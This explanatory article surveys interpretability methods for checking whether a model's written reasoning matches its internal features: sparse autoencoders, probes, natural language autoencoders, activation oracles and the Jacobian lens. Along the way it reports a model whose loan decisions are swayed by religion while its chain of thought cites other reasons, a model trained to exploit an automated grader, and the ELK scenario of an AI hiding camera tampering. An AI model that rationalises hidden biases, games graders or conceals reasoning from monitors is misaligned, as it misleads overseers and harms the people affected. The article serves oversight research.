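# Checking a model's stated reasoning against its internal features

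## What written reasoning can leave out, and how features are read from a model

Language models such as Claude and the GPT series produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Users read it to learn why a model answered as it did, and developers scan it for signs of trouble. But the chain of thought is also model output, and it can read well while leaving out what led to the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to check it against the model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes between receiving the question and producing the answer.

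In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, play a loan officer. They gave it pairs of applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other. Both chains of thought discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in each. The model called the ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the first application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the second. Neither chain of thought gave religion as a reason.

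One flipped pair is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The stronger evidence is that across all 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, a small gap that chance would produce about once in a million tries. Where the decision flipped, 12.4 percent of the responses cited religion, so someone who read only the chains of thought would mostly miss the effect.

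Religion here is an omission, a factor that changed the answer but is missing from the chain of thought. It is also a hidden heuristic, a shortcut or bias that drives the answer while the stated reasoning gives a different justification. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning describes what produced the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a plausible rationalisation after the fact. Latent knowledge is broader than any of these and covers all the information a model holds and can use without stating it, such as the fact that a question comes from a well-known test.

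Arcuschin and colleagues measure omission by writing two versions of each input, one that promotes a concept and one that diminishes it, and collecting the cases where the decision differs. If a statistical test shows that these flips favour one direction more than chance would explain, the concept influenced the decisions. They count the concept as unverbalised if the chain of thought cites it as a justification in at most 30 percent of the flipped cases. The counting is lenient towards the model. When the concept is religion, for example, a chain of thought that dismisses it as irrelevant counts as having mentioned it, although one that only repeats the line from the application does not. The 30 percent threshold is a judgement call, made partly to allow for errors by the language model that does the checking.

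This is a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs. It shows quite directly whether a factor influences the output, because the researchers control the input. But a person or another model must first think of the factor, such as religion, and be able to add it to the input and remove it. Editing loan applications won't reveal a fact that the model learned in training and uses on every application alike. White-box methods also read the model's internals, so in principle they can find a cause that nobody thought to vary.

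### Three claims that come apart

Showing from a model's internals that it left out its real reason requires establishing three claims: the model represents a factor internally, that representation drove this particular answer, and the written reasoning does not mention the factor. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, though people tend to treat them as one when they talk about what a model "really thinks".

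Suppose a model gets an exam question, and a stray note in the prompt gives the answer as B. The model encodes the note, works through the problem, writes that the note agrees with its own calculation, and answers B. If the note is removed, the model still answers B. So the model represented the note and mentioned it in its chain of thought, but the note didn't change its answer.

Now take a model that favours whichever option comes first when a question is close. Shuffle the options and the answer changes, so position drove the answer. Nothing inside the model need stand for the idea of a first option, because the tilt may just sit in the weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind. If the model closes with the stock phrase "when in doubt, go with the first", it has even mentioned the cause, more or less by luck. (This is contrived, but it isn't impossible.)

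Silence about a factor is the easiest of the three to establish. It counts as an omission only if separate evidence shows that the factor changed the answer. For example, a chain of thought about a loan does not mention the tides, but this is not an omission, because the model neither represented nor used them.

Most of the difficulty is in showing that a feature represented in the model also drove its answer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, distinguishes correlational evidence, that an internal quantity rises and falls with a property of interest, from causal evidence, that changing only that quantity moves the output in the predicted direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) makes finer distinctions: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". A component can matter because the model needs it to write any fluent text, and perturbing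 an activation can change the output regardless of what the activation represents.

One of Eftekharizadeh's results shows how easily a strong-looking number can be misread. The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model, in a separate turn, why it had chosen as it did, and looked for a direction in its internals that carried the expert's supposed choice. In the best case, the fit had an R² of 0.95, and edits along the direction had a clear effect. But a control direction, found by the same procedure with labels scrambled so that it could not carry the expert's choice, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the apparent use of the expert's opinion was a generic response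 to being edited.

An omission is not necessarily a lie. Eftekharizadeh points out that when an explanation leaves out a known cause, two accounts fit equally well. The computation that writes the explanation may not use the representation that drove the decision, and may instead build a plausible story from the answer alone. Or it may depend on that representation without naming it. Neither account requires an intention to hide. Showing deceit would take further evidence, such as signs that the model represents the true reason as something to keep from the reader. Intent matters less for oversight because, as Arcuschin and colleagues note, a person who relies on the chain of thought misses the bias whether or not it was concealed on purpose.

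The opposite error is to treat a failed search as proof of absence. A researcher who looks for religion in the loan model and finds nothing may have looked at the wrong layer or token, or the model may encode religion in a form that the tool cannot detect. Removing a representation and seeing no change is not decisive either. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Eftekharizadeh's rule is that a negative result supports only "not established". That seems right. A well-controlled positive finding can show that a model used an unstated factor, but no single null result can show that its chain of thought left nothing out.

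### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of the general problem. It asks how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but that its overseers cannot see. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge which predicted videos look good, and a search picks the actions that score best. Some of those action sequences tamper with the camera, so the diamond is gone but the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have registered the tampering. One could try to extract this information by adding a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions, and training it on easy scenes where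 people are sure of the truth. But two different reporters would do equally well on those scenes. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, which is where the answer matters and where no one can supply training labels. If the people who label the easy scenes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

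Christiano and colleagues were writing about a hypothetical, worst-case system, but the parallel with a chain of thought is close. Training a model on text that people find convincing could teach it to report what actually influenced its answer, or to give the reasons a sensible person would give. The two kinds of account look alike on ordinary questions. One response is to read the predictor directly instead of relying on the reporter, which requires knowing what can be read from it.

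### Activations and mixed neurons

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. The list computed at one layer for one token is called an activation. One can picture it as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that researchers often study, that space has 512 dimensions.

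Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each reads the running vector at a position and adds its own output to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Because it is a sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution and run the remaining layers on the result, and most interventions in this field depend on this ability.

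Most entries, or neurons, don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space and letting the directions overlap. In two dimensions only two directions can be perpendicular, but three can still point well apart. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular.

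The overlap is tolerable only because few concepts are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) lists four quantities, each much smaller than the next: the number of concepts active at any moment, the number of neurons, the total number of concepts, and the number of possible combinations.

The evidence for this picture is good but not conclusive. It comes largely from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied very small artificial networks and left open how much of their geometry would carry over to real ones. A neuron can also become mixed without anything being squeezed into too few dimensions. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among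 three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower average loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

The useful unit is a direction in activation space, not a neuron. Here, a feature is a direction that researchers interpret as representing one concept, though the same concept may well have other representations elsewhere in the model.

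### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few overlapping directions, one would like to recover the directions and the amounts. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that attempts this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give one of the simplest versions. Call the activation x. The encoder compares x with every direction in a dictionary and keeps only the positive matches:

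c = ReLU(Mx + b)

The rows of M are the dictionary directions f₁, f₂ and so on. Multiplying M by x measures how far x points along each of them, b shifts each measurement up or down, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The result c is the code, one number per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the active directions in those amounts:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts M and b over a great many activations to make this loss small:

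loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to total feature activity, which pushes the code to be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number doesn't change under small adjustments to the network, so it couldn't guide training. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every direction at length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving the code and doubling the length of the directions, without making the code any sparser.

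Later SAEs use different designs. Bricken and colleagues used separate weights for the encoder and decoder, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Barez and colleagues describe variants that drop the penalty on feature activity and keep only the k largest feature activations, and others that learn a separate threshold for each feature.

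Features get their labels after training, usually from another language model. Cunningham and colleagues collected passages on which a feature was active and asked GPT-4 to describe what the passages had in common. They then gave the model only the description and asked it to predict how active the feature would be on new passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

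Among their first five features from one early layer, the label "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no label. These are early results on a small model. On average, the features still scored well above neurons in early layers, but hardly better than them in the last layer. A label is a hypothesis about what a direction represents, and sometimes a poor one. Barez and colleagues list several ways features can mislead.

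The description covers only what activates a feature, so a second check looks at what the feature does. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that is active on apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was "s" as the next token, as in "let's". That is much more convincing than the label alone. For a decomposition to be useful, Bricken and colleagues require a feature's effects to be consistent with the circumstances in which it is active.

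Another test is whether the dictionary as a whole captures enough of the activation. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace an activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. A small loss means that the SAE kept most of what the model needed, but not that a person can make sense of the individual features, which the researchers treat as a separate question.

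### A worked example

Suppose the loan model had only two dimensions, and an SAE had found three directions, which its users label "high debt", "religion stated" and "long employment". The model reads an application and computes the activation x = (2.0, 1.1). Every entry of b is −0.1, and α is 0.2.

| Feature | Direction | Match with x | Code after b and ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
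| High debt | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 | (1.9, 0) |
| Religion stated | (0, 1) | 1.1 | 1.0 | (0, 1.0) |
| Long employment | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.08 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is the sum of the contributions, (1.9, 1.0). It differs from the true activation by 0.1 in each dimension, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The activity penalty is 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58, which brings the loss to 0.60.

A code of 2.0 and 1.1 would have given a perfect reconstruction, but its total would have been slightly worse, at 0.62, all from the penalty on activity. This penalty makes feature values in this kind of SAE a little too low, an effect known as shrinkage and a main reason for the later variants. Dropping the religion feature altogether would have been far worse, because the error alone would have risen to 1.22.

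Subtracting the religion feature's contribution from the original activation gives (2.0, 1.1) − (0, 1.0) = (2.0, 0.1). Whether this changes the answer depends on what the later layers do with the vector. If they approve the loan whenever twice the second number minus the first is positive, the score is 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2 before the removal and 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8 after it. The model switches from approving to rejecting, so religion drove the answer. If the later layers instead approve whenever 2.1 minus the first number is positive, the score is 0.1 both before and after, so religion played no part. The activation, the SAE and the feature's label are the same in both cases, so examining the code alone could not distinguish the two models.

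The same dictionary can also miss a concept that is present. Suppose an application activates "religion stated" and "long employment" at strength 1.0 each, with no high debt. The activation is (0, 1) + (−0.6, −0.8) = (−0.6, 0.2). Each of the two directions matches it by only 0.2, because they point partly against each other, and after the shift of −0.1 the code gives 0.1 for both. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss religion. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and much less overlap between any two directions, so failures this stark should be rarer. The same mechanism still applies, and it is one reason why a low feature value is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

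### Probes, the logit lens, ablation and steering

An SAE finds features without being told what to look for. A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have already labelled, such as whether an application mentions religion. A linear probe learns one direction and measures how far each activation points along it. High accuracy shows that the information is present, unless the probe has learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy comes from its own flexibility.

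Probes have had some success with the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes usually still recovered the correct answer, especially from the middle layers. This is good evidence of latent knowledge, but the probes alone don't show what the models used it for.

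The usual score for a probe or other detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If a probe gives two applications that mention religion 0.9 and 0.4, and two that don't 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are. If the stated reasoning leaves out the real cause of only one answer in ten thousand, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may still flag far more false cases than true ones.

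At the end of its last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there, and needs no training. When it works, it shows an answer forming layer by layer, sometimes well before the model writes it. It often fails in earlier layers, whose activations may not be in the format the final step expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, where nothing readable appears before layer 21. Newer tools are designed to read more, including the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences.

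Probes and lenses only read a model's activations, so they can support only the claim that the model represents something. Evidence about what drove the answer can come from ablation and steering, which change the activations.

Ablation subtracts a feature's contribution and lets the model continue running, as in the loan example. Wang and colleagues do this to whole groups of SAE features and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. With a probe, researchers can instead set the activation's component along the probe's direction to zero. In the loan example, this would leave (2.0, 0), which also removes the 0.1 not captured by the SAE feature. A drop in probability shows that the model was relying on whatever was removed. That may be more than the label covers, so careful researchers also remove other features of similar size and compare the results.

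In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or strengthen one already present, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If strengthening the "religion stated" direction turns rejections into approvals, the later layers can respond to that direction. But it may not have affected the decision on the original application, where the feature was perhaps weak or absent. Steering is therefore better evidence of what a direction can do than of why a model gave a particular answer.

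## Tools that turn activations into words

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a model's activations only with the features in its dictionary. If the SAE for the loan model has features only for high debt, stated religion and long employment, every application is represented as a mixture of those three, plus an error that nobody can read. If the model guesses an applicant's religion from a surname, the SAE has no feature for that guess and will show it as a faint mixture of other features, or miss it. A bigger dictionary helps, but an SAE learns features for concepts that come up often in its training data, so rare ones tend to be missing. Even a complete dictionary wouldn't show whether the model connects two features that are active together, such as "religion stated" and "default risk".

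In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model trained to exploit the flaws of an automated grader. Their SAE had features for separate quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the SAE's dictionary of features with ordinary language.

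### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is structured like an SAE, but it encodes an activation as text instead of a list of feature values. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried much of what the activation contained.

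Both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to explain a vector, with the activation inserted where one token's input would normally go, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. Write h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the rebuilt version. Training tries to make this small:

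loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the mean every time. If that guess has an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor has an average squared error of 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70 of the variance.

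Training directly from the copies fails because the verbalizer has never processed a middle-layer activation where a token would normally go, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore train both models on an easier task first. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to there. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This step alone brings variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

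To write these summaries, Opus is prompted to list what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. At this stage, the verbalizer therefore learns to imitate an outsider's guess about the model, made from the text alone. This is uncomfortably close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this training introduces unknown biases.

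The reinforcement learning stage uses no human labels and is meant to make the verbalizer guess less. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and a description earns a higher reward when it leads to a smaller reconstructor error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor trains on all three in the same step. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable prose.

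After this training the NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. This figure rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips. Reading activations also takes a lot of compute, because each description is about 500 tokens long, and the researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

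The descriptions also become more informative during training, according to five tests in which the researchers knew roughly what an activation should contain. Some gains are small. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent. As the researchers point out, a model that only read the original text would do well on all five tests, so the tests can't show that an NLA finds anything a careful reader would miss.

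### Whether the descriptions are true

High variance explained means that the text gives the reconstructor useful information. A person reading the text may not see that information, because the two models could have developed a private code that hides meaning in word order or odd phrasing. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes should break a code that relies on exact wording, but variance explained fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions didn't widen over training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered variance explained far more, as expected, because that also removes content.

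This is decent evidence that these NLAs are not using a code, but later ones might. In some early runs without the summary stage, the text became garbled while variance explained kept rising, and the researchers think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code.

The more immediate problem is that NLA descriptions make false claims about the passage the model was reading. The rate of false claims is substantial and stays about the same throughout training. To find out which claims are reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and compare them with the passage. Claims about themes were accurate more often than claims about details. For example, a description may correctly identify the subject as Korean historical records but name a chronicle that isn't in the passage.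 Most false claims were at least related to the passage's topic.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred from token to token were more often true. Neighbouring activations share nearly all their context, so ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations. In another test, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge whether any single claim was true.

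All of these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Finding an omitted reason requires claims about the model, such as that it suspects a test or fixed on an answer early, and there is no passage to compare those with. The same rules of thumb may work for these claims, but one reason for doubt is that the verbalizer is a capable language model and can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Given an activation that encodes a rejected loan and a religious phrase, it might well write that the model is biased against the religion, because that is how such stories usually go. A probe or an SAE does a simple calculation, so it is much less likely to add this kind of inference.

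Claims about the model can be tested by editing them to see whether its behaviour follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA description already mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results, Δ, to the model's own activation h at the line break:

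new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verse was odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. In Opus, then, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may be losing part of it.

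Pushing an activation towards "mouse" may just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model ever had a plan. The researchers address this objection with an experiment on a planted reward cue. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description altered which number the model chose, although the edit didn't name the new number. This is better evidence that a description can capture something the model uses, but it supports only the claims the researchers edited. Any other claim that matters needs its own test.

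### Activation oracles and leading questions

An NLA describes whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not be what an investigator wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer specific questions, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", about an activation inserted into its input. Karvonen and colleagues coined the name.

Training an oracle to answer questions about activations requires examples for which the answer is already known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a dataset by Pan and colleagues, in which an instruction at the start of each conversation sets some property of the rest. In one example, the assistant has to talk about quantum mechanics. The oracle is given an activation from that conversation and asked how the assistant engages the user. It learns to answer that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.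 Training on many such pairs is meant to teach the oracle to answer correctly about activations whose contents nobody knows.

This is almost the same position as that of the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which gives good answers wherever people can check them but may not be translating what the model knows anywhere else. An oracle, unlike an NLA, can also use the question to guess a likely answer. It can produce a sensible "yes" to "Did the applicant's religion count against them?" without using the activation at all. A "why" question is nearly as bad, since it presupposes that there is a reason to give.

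The oracles that the researchers trained gave some confident but fabricated answers. In a test about a request to bypass electronic locks, one invented a rationale about how memorable a brand name was. Rewording a question, for example from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", could shift scores by about 10 percent in either direction. The training recipe was minimal and used a single narrow dataset, so better-trained oracles may well be more reliable.

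Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than a prompted one. That seems right, but the absence of a mention doesn't show that the activation lacks the content, because an NLA's description is limited to a few hundred tokens and may leave something out. One sensible use of an oracle is to follow up on an unprompted mention with a neutral question, and to ask the same question about activations for which the answer should be no. If the oracle answers yes for those too, the question is producing the answer, rather than anything in the activation.

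### The Jacobian lens

NLAs and oracles can both make things up because both are language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It is one fixed matrix per layer and can produce only a ranked list of tokens.

The J-lens is a correction to the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it were already in the final layer's format. To find the right conversion, the researchers ask how the final layer would change if someone nudged the activation slightly. The Jacobian is the table of answers. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream per small change in one number of the middle-layer activation. For layer ℓ, the lens matrix is

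J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over a thousand samples of text, every token position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. Reading an activation h then takes one line:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

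As a toy example of the correction, suppose activations have two numbers, and the final layer scores the word "faith" by the first number and "debt" by the second. A middle layer stores debt in the first number, and later layers swap the two numbers. Given the activation (2.0, 0.1), the logit lens wrongly ranks "faith" first. The J-lens has learned the swap, so it converts the activation to (0.1, 2.0) and ranks "debt" first.

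A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both what an activation generally disposes the model to say and how the model happens to use it in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts largely removes the second effect. Counting later positions also matters because the model may only be able to express a concept several words later.

The J-lens is worse at predicting the next token than the logit lens and the tuned lens, a variant trained to match the model's final output, but this is an advantage for finding unstated steps. On a question where the model must identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from a little over a third of the way up. But the J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just give the next word.

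### Swapping an unspoken concept

The J-lens is built from effects on output, so its readouts unsurprisingly resemble what a model goes on to say. Gurnee and colleagues swap concepts to test whether the listed words also play a part in reasoning that the model never writes down. One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to get from webs to a spider and from a spider to eight, and "spider" appears in the middle-layer readouts, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the lens. The researchers measure how far the activation extends along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else unchanged. The model's answer changes from 8 to 6.

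They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time with a random substitute from the same category. The answer that fitted the substitute ranked first in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers tested whether the "spider" direction contains some of "8", in which case swapping it would also swap the answer directly. They compared the layers at which this swap worked with those at which a direct answer swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, which shouldn't happen if it were only swapping the answer. A rhyme provides a second kind of evidence. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 already represented "fight" before writing "Prepared to face the coming fight". When "fight" was swapped for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming"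 to "morning" is the important evidence, because the swap didn't target that word. The mouse edit had no comparable check.

The lens can read only a small part of an activation, never more than a tenth of the variance, but much of the unspoken reasoning seems to pass through that part. In a further test, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations, and split it into the part that lined up with the lens and the rest. Swapping the part that lined up changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which held most of the variance, changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent once the researchers stopped the concept from leaking back into the readable part.

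A readout can also mislead by showing a word that doesn't drive the model's output on the task at hand. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

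The other experiment shows the opposite failure. To break lines at a regular width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The model did this with no numbers in the readouts, and numbers appeared only when someone asked about the count. So a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might also operate without appearing in the readouts if training has reinforced it often enough. A bias against a religion in lending decisions could easily be that sort of habit, in which case an empty readout would not rule it out.

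The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. Other concepts are spread over many tokens, and some readouts make no sense. A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" could fit together in several ways. The researchers have a method for adding longer words and phrases, but they suspect it can be improved.

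### Objections, replications and the J++ lens

Anthropic published invited replies from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory that the title refers to. According to this theory, the brain has a small shared workspace whose contents are available to many processes at once, and those contents are what a person is conscious of. Much of the commentary is about consciousness, but some of the objections concern what a J-lens readout means.

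One concern was that the paper's estimate of 25 concepts at a time in the readable part of an activation looked high next to the three or four items of human working memory. Gurnee and colleagues responded by having the model read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list moved to a new category, the old one was gone within a few words. This matters when looking for an omitted reason, because a factor that mattered at one token may have left the readout a few tokens later.

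Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the paper hadn't shown all-or-nothing entry, which in brains marks the moment when something becomes conscious. The researchers then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activation was close to that of one country or the other. So a clean readout in the middle layers may hide ambiguity in the input.

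A third suggestion led to an experiment on avoidance. The model read a passage about croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers of the readable band hardly affected how well the model named the implied country, but it made the model roughly five times as likely to say that country when it was supposed to avoid it. A concept can thus shape an answer by keeping a word out of it, and someone reading only the answer would not notice.

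Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the evidence for a store of unspoken intermediate steps persuasive and tried to reproduce it on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. The multilingual tests replicated, and swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests did not replicate, possibly because of experimenter error or a weaker model, according to Nanda. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, because "France" and "Paris" may share a general Frenchness, so that the model needs no second step and swapping one partly swaps the other. The comparison of layers answers this objection for the Claude models, but it remains open for Qwen. Nanda expects many false positives and considers the lens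 clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

A forum post titled *J-Lens* reports that the J-lens failed on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The logit lens beat it at all 11 layers on one measure, and refitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sequences were enough for Sonnet 4.5, so too little data is not an obvious explanation. More likely, GPT-2 does little multi-step reasoning for a lens to find. The original paper covered large models and left open whether small ones have a comparable workspace. Until that is settled, a J-lens on a small model needs checking against known intermediate steps before anyone relies on it.

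Later versions are designed to reduce the noise. *R-Lens* changes the backward pass, the calculation that traces small changes from the output back through the layers, so that fewer errors build up. This gives clearer readouts in early layers and picks up some concepts that the J-lens misses. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It adopts that change and also replaces the J-lens's averaging, which gives every token position equal weight even though some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly remove the bad clusters. A final filter removes spurious tokens from the readout.

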